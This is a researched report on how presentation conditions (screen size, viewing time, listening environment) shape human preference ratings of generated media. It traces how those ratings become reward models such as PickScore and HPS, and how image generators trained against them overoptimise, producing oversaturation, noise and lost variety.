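# Viewing and listening conditions in human evaluation of generated images, video and audio

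## How ratings become rewards, and where presentation enters

In human evaluation of generated media, people look at or listen to the output of an image, video or audio generator and say how good it is. Developers use these ratings to rank systems, in papers and on public leaderboards, and to train them, by fitting a second model to the ratings and then adjusting the generator to raise that model's predictions. Each rating is a person's reaction to a picture on a particular screen, or to a voice in a particular pair of headphones. Picture size, viewing time, background noise and many other conditions affect that reaction, and the people who later use the ratings often know very little about these conditions.

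### From a prompt to a reward

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web application in which a user types a text prompt, such as a fox in a snowy wood, and sees two generated images. The user clicks the better one or declares a tie, a new image replaces the rejected one, and the round repeats until the user changes the prompt. By the time of the paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 such judgements. The users came through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and presumably judged the images on whatever phone or computer they had to hand. The operators banned people who judged unreasonably fast, which in effect set a crude minimum viewing time.

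Each vote leaves behind a record: the prompt, the two images and a label for the winner. A reward model is a model that learns from many such records to predict which output people prefer. The one that Kirstain and colleagues trained, PickScore, starts from CLIP, an existing network that turns texts and images into lists of numbers, so that a caption and a matching picture get similar lists. For a prompt x and an image y the score is

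s(x, y) = E_txt(x) · E_img(y) · T

where the two E's are the lists, the first dot multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, and T is a scaling factor. Two scores then give a predicted share of the vote for the first image:

p₁ = exp s(x, y₁) / (exp s(x, y₁) + exp s(x, y₂))

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. A lead of half a point gives a predicted preference of 62 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to bring these predictions as close as possible to the recorded votes, with a tie counting as half a vote for each image. On votes not used in training, PickScore matched the user's choice 70.5 per cent of the time. Human annotators matched it 68.0 per cent of the time, though they were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind.

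*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used PickScore as the reward for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image generator, by reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images and PickScore scores them all. The method subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so four images that score 21, 22, 22 and 23 come out at about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update then makes the steps that led to the last image more likely and the steps that led to the first less likely. Over training, the average PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.41. By the formula above, an image at the new average should beat one at the old average about 84 per cent of the time.

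This stage requires no human viewers. It relies on votes that people cast earlier on images from other generators, and these votes stay in use for years. *FestDPO* (2026) still uses the second release of Pick-a-Pic, which has 851,293 pairs from older generators such as Stable Diffusion 2.1, and *Flow-DPPO* (2026) uses PickScore as one of its training rewards.

### Scores, comparisons and overoptimisation

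Pick-a-Pic collects comparisons. The older practice, in broadcasting and telephony, is to ask for a score on each item by itself, commonly on a five-point scale from bad to excellent, and to average the scores. If five listeners give a synthetic voice 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3, its mean opinion score (MOS) is 4.0. Comparisons give a win rate, the share of pairings in which people prefer one system's output. If people prefer system A in 62 of 100 pairings with system B, A's win rate is 62 per cent. Researchers have to report how they handle ties, since dropping them and splitting them give different figures. Single-item scores can be used to build a reward just as well as comparisons can. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained a generator using a predictor built from 176,000 human ratings between 1 and 10.

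Any such predictor is a stand-in for people's judgement, and training pushes the generator towards outputs that the predictor rates higher than people would. Black and colleagues trained a generator to make pictures of a given number of animals, using rewards from a network that describes images in words. The generator began writing something like the requested number on the picture. One high-scoring result has "sixx ttutttas" written above a group of eight turtles instead of six.

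Rewards that come from preference votes fail in the same way as that reward, which did not. As training continues against a reward model, the predicted score rises but the quality that people would judge falls. This is called reward overoptimisation or, more commonly, reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports over-saturated colours and distorted objects among its effects. Loss of variety is a less obvious effect. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a penalty for straying from the original generator, the outputs converged on one style, and different random starts gave nearly the same picture. The automatic quality measures did not fall. With the penalty, the variety survived at almost the same score (23.31). A rater who saw the pictures from the run without the penalty one at a time could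 not have noticed the loss of variety.

*GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes the problem as a gap between the proxy score, which the reward model gives, and the gold score, or "true evaluation". But people's judgement of an image depends on what they could make out, so it is not a fixed quantity for a reward model to approximate. A reward model can fail by mispredicting votes, or by accurately predicting the votes of people who could not see the fault. More votes of the same kind help only with the first failure. Black and colleagues knew of no general method for preventing overoptimisation, and picked by hand the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate. That check also depends on how large the sample images were and how long somebody looked at them.

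### What reached the eye or ear

The presentation condition is everything about how an item reaches the rater. Its parts differ by medium.

| Medium | Parts of the presentation condition |
|---|---|
| Images | Size on the screen, with any rescaling or cropping; viewing distance; the screen's resolution, brightness and colour; light in the room; time; zoom; whether a rival image stands alongside |
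| Video | All of the above, and also clip length, smoothness of playback, sound, and whether the rater can pause, replay or skip |
| Audio | Headphones or loudspeakers; loudness; background noise; clip length; replay, and switching between versions |

This report refers repeatedly to two combinations of these settings. Casual presentation is small, brief or partial, on ordinary equipment, as in a phone feed. Scrutinising presentation is full-size or complete, on adequate equipment, with enough time and the means to inspect details. Most studies fall between the two. *CSFlow* (2026) had volunteers compare generated images at their original 512 by 512 pixels on a laptop or larger display, but did not otherwise control viewing conditions. *GeneVA* (2025), a collection of human annotations of generated video, required people to watch each clip to the end before marking its faults.

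Broadcasting engineers have long treated viewing conditions as part of the test method. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has issued guidance on judging television pictures since 1974, and its *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) covers both viewing conditions and grading scales. A companion ITU text, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications*, also covers audio and the comparison of one device across several environments. But Pinson, Janowski and colleagues (2012) noted in *The Influence of Subjects and Environment on Audiovisual Subjective Tests* that the field's best practices were developed before smartphones and tablets. Much of the preference collection for generators has also developed outside this tradition.

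Preference datasets therefore usually store the vote but not the presentation conditions that affected it. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) note that training pipelines observe only the final choice. They tracked the gaze of thirty people, who sat about 60 centimetres from a 24.1-inch monitor and could take as long as they liked over each pair of generated images. People took 11 seconds on average to vote, and in that time they looked at the winning image for 2.30 seconds and the losing one for 2.13. Two seconds may be enough to judge composition and colour, but it may not be enough to check the fingers of a hand in the background, and the analysis did not cover which parts of an image people looked at. The researchers had also removed pairs with severe artefacts (generator faults such as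 a grid pattern or a malformed hand) from the existing datasets they used, so the timings describe choices between fairly clean pictures.

The gap predates generated images. *KonX* (Wiedemann, Hosu and colleagues, 2022) found that earlier collections of rated photographs scored each picture at only one size, and that in crowdsourced collections it was often unclear how well that size was controlled. Later users treated the score as a property of the file.

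### A shift for everyone, or for one system

Missing information about presentation does harm when the viewing or listening conditions affect some systems' scores more than others'. Suppose that system A makes striking pictures, with dramatic light and a handsome face in the middle, but fuses fingers and leaves a faint grid over smooth areas. System B makes plainer pictures with sound details. Raters first see both as thumbnails on a phone, then at full size on a good monitor. The invented scores below show two ways the second round might turn out.

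| | MOS of A | MOS of B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 4.2 | 3.8 | A by 0.4 |
| Monitor, if the change affects both alike | 3.8 | 3.4 | A by 0.4 |
| Monitor, if the change exposes A's faults | 3.3 | 3.7 | B by 0.4 |

In the middle row, all raters have become stricter by the same amount. A MOS from one study can't be compared with a MOS from the other, but the ranking within each study is the same, so the leaderboard order and a buyer's choice would not change. In the bottom row, A has lost 0.9 and B only 0.1. This is a condition-by-system interaction, meaning that the difference between two systems changes with the presentation condition. Here the change is large enough to reverse the order, while a smaller one might only shrink A's lead.

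Paired comparison removes the uniform shift, because the same person sees both images on the same screen. It doesn't remove the interaction, because a thumbnail hides A's fused fingers and B has no comparable flaw to hide. A reward model trained on the phone votes will reward dramatic light and give little or no penalty for bad hands, even though the votes are honest and the model may fit them very well. A generator trained on that reward will then produce images more like A.

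Measurements on photographs suggest that real changes of condition mix the two effects. Wiedemann and colleagues had eighteen freelancers, mostly with experience in photography or graphic design, rate the same 420 photographs at three sizes. Scores differed significantly between every pair of sizes. Pictures of middling quality gained most from appearing small, while the few very bad ones looked bad at any size. The order of the pictures mostly survived. The rank correlation (1 would mean an identical order) was 0.97 when one version was twice as wide as the other and 0.93 when it was four times as wide. But the set ran from poor to very good photographs, with the blur and noise that cameras produce, and a wide spread of quality makes the order more stable. Two strong generators are much closer in quality and may fail in different ways, so a smaller change could be enough to reverse their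 order.

Viewing time can also affect judgements of some images more than others. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people judged whether pictures were real or generated after seeing them for a set time. Their accuracy on real photographs levelled off at about 77 per cent by five seconds, but their accuracy on generated ones kept rising, to 82 per cent at twenty seconds. Spotting a fake is a different task from choosing a favourite, since a person may notice a flaw and not mind it, but the extra seconds did help people see something in the generated pictures that they had missed in a short look. Similarly, *Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test* (2020) reports that 22 listeners needed a larger difference in speech quality to notice it in a noisy room than in a silent one. If two voice generators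 differ by less than listeners can notice in a noisy room, preferences collected there would be close to chance, even if listeners would prefer one of them in silence.

### Appeal against inspection

Striking but flawed pictures also arise in practice. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank faces in sets of four. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were photographs of real people. Participants tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even between two real photographs, where a difference in realism could not explain the preference.

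The researchers then simulated a leaderboard from these rankings using Elo, the chess system for converting wins and losses into ratings. Attractive generated faces finished about 124 points ahead of less attractive real ones, equivalent to winning about two contests in three. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller in that comparison, so the two leads are not directly comparable. Asking for "image fidelity/quality" instead of aesthetic preference reduced the effect of attractiveness but did not eliminate it.

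Reward models trained on such votes can show the same pattern. In an example from Mannering and colleagues, PickScore and three other preference models all gave a higher score to an attractive face with visible artefacts than to an unattractive face from a much stronger generator. The attractive face came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022, and the unattractive one from GPT-Image-2, which dates from 2026.

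None of this work varied the presentation. Participants who took longer over the survey tended to show less of the bias, as one would expect if a closer look favours fidelity, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Some of the advantage of appeal is also legitimate. A person can examine a picture at full size, see a malformed hand and still like the picture, and a reward should reflect that. The problem is the votes that would have gone the other way after closer inspection, which cannot be identified from the stored data. The question for anyone who runs or reads such a study is therefore when presentation lets general appeal outweigh faults that closer inspection would reveal.

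## Which faults reward training introduces, and what the reward model can see

The faults that reward training introduces differ in what a rater needs to notice them. Oversaturated colour is obvious in a thumbnail, but fine noise can disappear at that size. The table sorts faults that researchers have reported in image generators by what the rater needs.

| What a rater needs | Faults | Reward models behind them |
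|---|---|---|
| A full-size or magnified view | High-frequency noise, over-detailed texture | ImageReward |
| A view large enough for the affected part | Duplicated limbs, warped objects, merged bodies | HPS, an object detector, a prompt-matching model |
| Any view | Oversaturated, muted or unnaturally dark colour; repeated objects; prompt text worked into the picture | HPSv2 and HPSv2.1, PickScore, UnifiedReward, CLIPScore |
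| Several outputs together | Lost variety | PickScore, ImageReward |

The first column is partly a matter of judgement. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation* that the noise in their images is harder to see at smaller sizes, but they did not test raters at different sizes. A faint regular grid would also belong in the top row. All the entries come from still images. Video can flicker and a synthetic voice can turn metallic, and results on still images don't show which rewards lead to those faults, or how often.

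### Faults that show without close inspection

In their study of reward hacking, Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro under four different rewards. The first was HPS (Human Preference Score), a preference model built on CLIP, as PickScore is. The second was an object detector, which checks that the things named in the prompt are in the picture. The third was a language model fine-tuned to judge whether picture and prompt match, and the fourth combined HPS with the detector. Each reward mostly improved the measures that resembled it. HPS made colours vivid and over-saturated but made the objects worse, and training with it began to break down soon after step 1,200 of roughly 3,000. The detector and the prompt-matching model led to plain scenes with an object in the middle. All four rewards produced broken structure, including tennis rackets bent into impossible shapes,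 duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

They then checked whether existing reward models could have prevented this. They assembled 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one containing an artefact, and counted how often each model scored the clean one higher, with a tie counting as half. ImageReward, another preference model, did best at 0.68. HPS scored 0.53, barely above chance. A widely used aesthetic predictor scored 0.42 and an image-quality measure called MANIQA 0.39, so both favoured the faulty picture more often than the clean one. The object detector tied on 143 of the 202 pairs, as expected, because it only checks whether a racket is present.

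Most of these faults are fairly large. An extra arm covers hundreds or thousands of pixels and remains visible even when the image is shrunk a lot, so lost resolution is a poor explanation for the low scores.

The same point is clearer with colour. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, a stronger generator, with the Flow-GRPO method described earlier. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising while the pictures became severely oversaturated at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, a language model that scores images, the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark, and again the score rose throughout. Even a tiny copy of a picture preserves its overall colour and brightness, so these faults were present in the reward models' input and still scored highly.

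Wang and colleagues blame the way the method turns scores into updates. Because it divides by the group's standard deviation, scores of 21.99, 22, 22 and 22.01 produce exactly the same values as the 21, 22, 22 and 23 of the earlier example. When a reward model gives almost identical scores to similar pictures, as HPSv2 tends to, a tiny difference that may only be a quirk of the model can change the generator as much as a large one would. They call this an illusory advantage.

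The proposed remedy replaces scores with win rates. A comparison model judges every pair in a group of eight images, and each image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Training stayed stable, and the images kept FLUX's original look. Even converting UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates removed much of the darkening. The change of objective clearly matters, but the proposed explanation is less certain. A lead of 0.01 also becomes an outright win in a pairwise comparison, so win rates exaggerate trivial differences too. They may help for another reason, such as stopping one outlying score from dominating its group.

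The generator trained on HPSv2 tended to produce oversaturated pictures, but other automatic measures would not have revealed the fault. It scored higher than the original FLUX on PickScore (22.62 against 22.42), ImageReward (1.34 against 1.27) and an aesthetic predictor (6.20 against 6.13), none of which was used in its training. A person comparing thumbnails could have seen the change but might not have objected to it. Casual raters may well like strong colour, and HPSv2 presumably favours it because it was trained on people's votes.

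The same reward model can also produce different faults. Li and colleagues got muted colours when they optimised heavily for PickScore. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, used PickScore only to pick the best candidates over several rounds of generation, and got excessive saturation. Knowing which reward model was used is therefore not enough to predict the faults, so someone has to look at what the particular generator produces.

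A loss of variety is visible only across several outputs. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 with ImageReward as the reward model and measured how evenly its pictures of people were spread over four skin-tone groups. A score of 0 means equal shares, and about 0.87 means that everyone falls into one group. The score rose from 0.567 to 0.659 after training.

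### What a 224-pixel input leaves out

Fine faults raise a separate problem, because the reward model may never receive them. ImageReward, HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIPScore (which measures only how well a picture matches its text) all shrink the picture to 224 by 224 pixels before they score it. For a picture 1,024 pixels wide, that is a reduction by a factor of

1,024 / 224 ≈ 4.57

A repeating pattern needs at least two pixels per cycle, one for the light part and one for the dark. A row of 224 pixels can therefore carry at most 112 cycles, and 112 cycles spread over the original width make one cycle every

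1,024 / 112 ≈ 9.1 pixels

The small picture can't accurately show a pattern that repeats faster than that, such as a grid with a line every eight pixels.

What replaces the eight-pixel grid in the smaller picture depends on how the software resizes. Anti-aliasing averages neighbouring pixels before sampling, so the light and dark parts of the grid largely cancel out and leave an even tone. Irregular noise fades less completely. Each pixel of the small picture averages about 21 pixels of the original (4.57 squared), which cuts noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel by a factor of about 4.57. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels out of 255 drops to about 2.

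When software shrinks an image without anti-aliasing, it keeps scattered pixels and skips the ones between, which turns fine patterns into coarse ones that were not in the original. For example, lines repeating every four pixels make 256 cycles across a 1,024-pixel image. Sampled at only 224 points, they become 256 − 224 = 32 broad stripes, repeating every seven pixels of the small image. The reward model then receives a different fault from the one a person would see at full size, and it may have learnt nothing about such stripes from the votes it was trained on.

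If two versions of a portrait differ only in a fine grid, and averaging removes the grid, both reach the reward model as the same small picture and get the same score. If the generator begins to add the grid, this reward won't train it to stop. Better votes don't help, because even if careful raters at large monitors marked the grid down every time, a model trained on their votes couldn't learn from a difference that its input doesn't contain. This failure adds to those caused by mispredicted votes and by votes from people who could not see the fault.

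### A test of the resizing explanation

The experiments of Li and colleagues count against the idea that small inputs cause noisy pictures, although their first results support it.

They trained a fast generator, which needs two to four steps per picture where its teacher, Stable Diffusion 2.1, takes fifty. The generator had to imitate the teacher and please a reward model at the same time, by minimising

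L = L_imitation − β × reward

where β sets how hard the training pushes on the reward. Unlike Flow-GRPO, this method works out how each small change to a picture would alter its score (the gradient) and adjusts the generator accordingly.

Training with ImageReward as the reward introduced high-frequency noise into the pictures. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how far generated pictures are from real photographs (lower is better), rose from 19.05 without any reward to 42.69. HPSv2.1 still rated the noisy generator higher on prompts for photographs, at 31.83 against 19.17 for the version trained without a reward. Li and colleagues conjectured that the resizing step had hidden the noise, and urged the designers of future reward models to remove that step.

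They then set β extremely high and trained on HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIPScore in turn. None of the three produced high-frequency noise. HPSv2.1 led to repeated objects and stronger saturation, PickScore to muted colours, and CLIPScore to pictures with the prompt's text visible in them. All three shrink pictures to 224 pixels, as ImageReward does, so a low input resolution is not enough on its own to cause the noise.

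If averaging removes the noise before ImageReward scores the image, the noise is neither penalised nor rewarded, so something else must introduce it. It might be a by-product of some coarser change that raises the score. Or imperfect anti-aliasing might let the noise through in an altered form that happens to raise the score. Li and colleagues did not separate these possibilities.

The training method may also contribute to these faults. Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageReward in several ways, and two gradient methods, ReFL and DRaFT, often produced over-detailed pictures full of high-frequency noise. Their own reinforcement learning method, which uses only the score, ranked first of five in human preference. ReFL ranked fourth, although its average ImageReward score on one set of prompts was much higher (1.290 against 0.845). Zhang and colleagues suspect that direct access to the gradient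 makes a reward model easier to exploit. That can't fully explain the noise, because Li and colleagues followed the gradient of all four reward models and got noise from only one. In both papers, the noise appeared when ImageReward was combined with gradient training, and the reason is still unexplained.

A reward model with a small input can't be relied on to keep fine faults out of pictures. Study designers therefore have reason to inspect the pictures at full size, although a small input doesn't predict that such faults will be present.

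### Remedies

Li and colleagues removed the noise with a latent proxy reward model. Their generator first produces a latent, a compressed numerical version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels. The proxy scores latents directly, so it doesn't need to shrink anything. At each training step it takes one latent from a real picture, one from the generator and one from a slightly older copy of the generator, and is trained to match ImageReward's ranking of each pair. The generator follows only the proxy's gradient, never ImageReward's.

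With the proxy, FID fell from 42.69 to 17.20, better than with no reward. But the proxy is trained on preferences from ImageReward, which still works at 224 pixels, so it can't learn from them to penalise noise that the shrinking removes. It could if the pairs were weighted in favour of the real picture, an option Li and colleagues mention. The proxy may help simply by exerting a weaker influence on the generator. On photograph prompts, the gain in HPSv2.1 score over the version without a reward shrank by about 40 per cent, from 12.7 points to 7.6. The human raters in the study compared only generators trained without the proxy, so the only evidence for it is FID and inspection of samples.

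Hong and colleagues left the existing rewards alone and added one for artefacts, ArtifactReward. It puts a yes-or-no question to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model (a language model that also takes images): does this picture contain unrealistic artefacts? The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two answers,

R = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

An automatic search using only about 200 example pictures improved the wording of the question. The final version is an instruction to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic style. With this wording, the model scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, an accuracy of 0.80. When the researchers added it to training with HPS, realism on the WISE benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. GPT-4o did the grading, so the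 evaluation misses any fault that GPT-4o misses. Still, the result suggests that asking explicitly about artefacts can improve realism beyond what a general preference score achieves.

Pinterest enlarged its reward model's input. *Pinterest Canvas* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that paints new backgrounds behind products in advertisements and extends pictures at the top and bottom. It makes several candidates at 416 by 608 pixels, and a reward model trained on past human reviews picks the best. The reward model used to take pictures padded to a square and reduced to 224 by 224. By the arithmetic above, this shrank the picture by a factor of 2.7 and lost any pattern that repeats more often than about every 5.4 pixels. The reward model now takes the candidates at their full size.

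The Pinterest team gives better capture of fine detail as one reason for enlarging the reward model's input, but reports no separate test of this change. The team also began to include the original photograph alongside the generated one, and found that this improved defect detection. The reward model is used only to rank and filter candidates, not to train the generator, so the system provides no evidence on whether a larger input would prevent overoptimisation. The winning candidate is enlarged threefold after scoring, to 1,248 by 1,824 pixels, so the reward model can't detect faults introduced at that stage. Human review is also limited, because the instructions for background pictures tell reviewers to view the output for around five seconds.

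### Current reward models and judges

HPSv3, the reward model of Ma and colleagues, is built on a vision-language model and trained on pictures resized to 448 by 448 pixels. At that size, a 1,024-pixel picture shrinks by a factor of 2.3, and the finest pattern that can survive repeats about every 4.6 pixels in the original. HPSv3 predicted people's choices on its own test set 76.9 per cent of the time, against 63.5 per cent for a version built on CLIP. The larger input probably explains little of this gap, because a version with a smaller vision-language model, trained under the same conditions, reached only 66.3 per cent. Ma and colleagues did not test the effect of input size separately.

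Many researchers now also use general-purpose vision-language models as judges, as Hong and colleagues did with GPT-4o. The companies that provide these models set their own limits on image size. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out these limits for seven current models, partly from documentation and partly by measurement. The table shows how the limits apply to a typical generated picture, alongside the older reward models for comparison.

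| Model | What arrives from 1,024 × 1,024 | What arrives from 4,000 × 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, HPSv2.1, PickScore, CLIPScore | 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Full size | 2,212 × 1,659 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.8 Flash, default setting | Full size (estimated) | About 2,300 on the long side (estimated) |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, default setting | Full size | Full size |
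| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" setting | Full size | 1,824 × 1,368 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Full size | Full size |

All of these judges therefore receive a picture of ordinary generated size at full resolution. Despite its name, the "high" setting for the OpenAI models shrinks large pictures that the default would leave unchanged. The default, however, rejects very large pictures, such as one of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels.

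A model can fail to use detail that is present in the pixels it receives. Vohra and Xu tested whether models could read a five-character code on a plain grey background, with a red ring marking its position. On a canvas of 1,024 by 768 pixels, every model could read half the codes when the capitals were 6 pixels tall or less. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed capitals of 4.2 pixels on that canvas and 12 pixels on one of 8,000 by 6,000. These are best-case results, because crisp black letters inside a red ring are much easier to find than a faint grid that the model hasn't been told about. When a photograph had lost the detail needed to answer a question, Claude and Gemini both answered about half the time that they could not tell, but Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43 to 48 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 9 per cent for Claude.

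A vision-language model may also miss a malformed hand because the hand is too small in the picture. These models divide a picture into patches, or tokens, often 28 or 32 pixels on a side. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) sent about 187,000 requests to twelve models and found that a model's chance of finding an object depends on how many tokens the object spans. They recommend at least 1.5 tokens per side, which is 48 pixels for GPT and Qwen models and 42 for Claude. A background hand 30 pixels wide spans only about 0.94 tokens for a GPT model, even when the model receives the whole picture at full size. Cropping the picture around the hand and enlarging the crop 1.6 times would bring the hand to 48 pixels.

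A higher resolution is not always better. When Shi and colleagues sent large architectural drawings through GPT-5.6's high-resolution mode, a combined measure of missed and false findings (1 is perfect) fell from 0.89 to 0.33. Packing eight sections of a drawing into one request, with the scale held constant, also cut the share of symbols found from 0.77 to 0.47. All these tests involved finding copies of a known symbol. A judge of generated pictures has to notice that something is wrong without an example of it, so the thresholds are rough guides and probably optimistic. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues found that vision-language models did not consistently detect subtle defects, and kept two trained human reviewers on every selected picture.

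The most reliable way to test whether a judge or reward model can detect a fault is to add the fault, such as a faint eight-pixel grid or fine noise, to copies of clean pictures and see whether the scores drop. Human raters can score the same pairs on the screens used in the study. If they score the damaged copies as highly as the clean ones, their ratings can't show whether a generator has that fault.

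## Finding out how existing ratings were collected

Adding faults to clean pictures can test viewing conditions only while the raters and their screens are still available. For older votes, evidence about viewing conditions has to come from the paper and its appendices, the instructions to raters, the voting page, and any data stored with each vote. An audit checks these sources for a fixed list of settings, which new studies should also report.

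### What to look for and report

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Pixels delivered | Width and height of the file that reached the rater, and any shrinking, cropping or recompression on the way |
| Size on screen | Width of the picture in centimetres, and viewing distance |
| Device | Phone, tablet, laptop or monitor; screen size and resolution; how many raters used each |
| Zoom | Whether raters could enlarge the picture, how far, and how many did |
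| Time | Minimum and maximum allowed; median and spread of the time people took |
| Playback equipment | Headphones, loudspeakers or a phone's own speaker |
| Loudness | A fixed level, or whatever each rater chose |
| Share of the clip played | Clip length, how much of it raters played before voting, and replays |
| Instructions | Exact wording, training examples, and any faults that raters had to look for or ignore |

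The number of pixels delivered doesn't determine an image's size on screen. A phone may receive all 1,024 pixels of a picture's width and display them in six centimetres. A browser on a high-density laptop screen often spreads each image pixel over four screen pixels, so "original resolution" doesn't determine the width either.

"Not stated" should mean that the auditor read the relevant documents and didn't find the setting, and "not checked" that nobody has looked yet. Inferred settings should also be labeled as inferences, since they can be wrong. For example, people who vote through a mobile app are probably using a phone, but some will be using a tablet.

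Some missing details can be recovered later. Vote timestamps give a rough viewing time, and the voting page's code often sets the width of the picture. The researchers may also remember what screens they used.

### What the collections report

Four datasets supply votes to widely used reward models. PickScore uses Pick-a-Pic. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected 136,892 comparisons in two months from trained annotators hired through a professional company. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced HPDv2, which has 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs of images. HPSv3 mainly uses its successor, HPDv3.

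For *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) used a system from Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, to gather over 2 million votes on 4,512 images. The votes came from 144,292 people in 145 countries.

Laboratory studies are far smaller. In *Exploring the Naturalness of AI-Generated Images*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) had 30 people rate 6,049 images for the AGIN database. In *AIGCIQA2023*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) had 28 students rate 2,400 images. In *A Perceptual Quality Assessment Exploration for AIGC Images*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) had 22 students rate 1,080 images for AGIQA-1K.

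The table also includes CSFlow and the Adv-GRPO study, *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which both used votes to compare versions of a generator.

| Collection | Device and distance | Image size | Time | What raters judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues | Web app; device and distance not stated | Not stated | No limit stated; ban for unreasonably fast voting | Which image they prefer, or a tie |
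| ImageReward, Xu and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Match to prompt, fidelity, harmlessness, then a ranking |
| HPDv2, *Human Preference Score v2* | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Preference; wording not checked |
| HPDv3, Ma and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Averages of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds for two example pairs | Preference, weighing detail, artistry and other qualities |
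| Rapidata, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen | Mobile apps; distance not stated | Not stated | 12.5 seconds on average for up to three comparisons | Preference, coherence or match to caption |
| *CSFlow* | Laptop or larger; distance uncontrolled | 512 × 512 pixels; width on screen uncontrolled | Not stated | Preference for quality, realism and aesthetics |
| AGIN, Chen and colleagues | 27-inch monitor, 2,560 × 1,440, about 70 cm | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | Technical quality, rationality, naturalness |
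| AIGCIQA2023, Wang and colleagues | iMac, up to 4,096 × 2,304, about 60 cm | Not stated | Not stated | Quality, authenticity, match to prompt |
| AGIQA-1K, Zhang and colleagues | iMac, up to 4,096 × 2,304, about 45 cm | Not stated | About 200 images in under half an hour | Overall quality |
| Adv-GRPO, Mao and colleagues | Not in the text | Not in the text | Not in the text | Quality, aesthetics, match to prompt |
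| Public image, video and music arenas | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The table has no column for zoom because none of the protocols checked mentions it. All the named collections consist of still images, so loudness and clip length don't apply.

Arenas are websites that rank competing generators on a leaderboard using visitors' votes on their outputs. The live voting page is the best evidence of how an arena presents those outputs. An auditor can open it on a phone and on a laptop, measure the pictures with a ruler, and try to enlarge them. On a video or music arena, the auditor can also test whether the page accepts a vote before the clip has finished. Dated screenshots are worth keeping, since the operator may change the layout but still pool old and new votes. If the operator releases the device type with each vote, the auditor can rank the generators separately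 for phones and computers. A difference between the two rankings would not prove that the device caused it, because phone users may also have different tastes.

### How the collection method affects the votes

Kirstain and colleagues give few details about the display in their written protocol, but they describe a procedure in which users can see one image for longer than the other. Each new image replaces only the loser, so an image that lasts to the third round may have been in view three times as long as its rival. The user has had more chances to find its faults, but also more time to grow fond of it. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is stronger, but anyone with the order of the votes could compare how often new images beat those that had already lasted one, two or more rounds.

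For ImageReward, annotators first rated each image by itself on seven-point scales. They then dragged four to nine images for the same prompt into five slots, from best to worst. The system rejected any ranking that contradicted the earlier scores, so annotators who noticed a fault only in the side-by-side view had to go back and change a score before the fault could affect the ranking.

Annotators also ticked boxes for particular problems. They reported body problems, such as incoherent or misshapen limbs, in about 21 per cent of images on average across types of prompt. Xu and colleagues also provided boxes for repeated objects and for images "too blurred to see objects", but none for fine noise or a grid pattern, so the problem labels can't show whether annotators saw such faults. Annotators could still give an image a lower fidelity rating because of them. The missing box doesn't explain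 why training on ImageReward led to high-frequency noise in the experiments described earlier.

For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues told annotators to disregard the effect of image size. That may stop people from favouring the larger picture, but it can't help them see a fault too small to make out. Response times varied widely. For one example pair, the average was 9.6 seconds, but individual answers took between 1.3 and 22.8 seconds. For another pair, at least one answer took less than a second.

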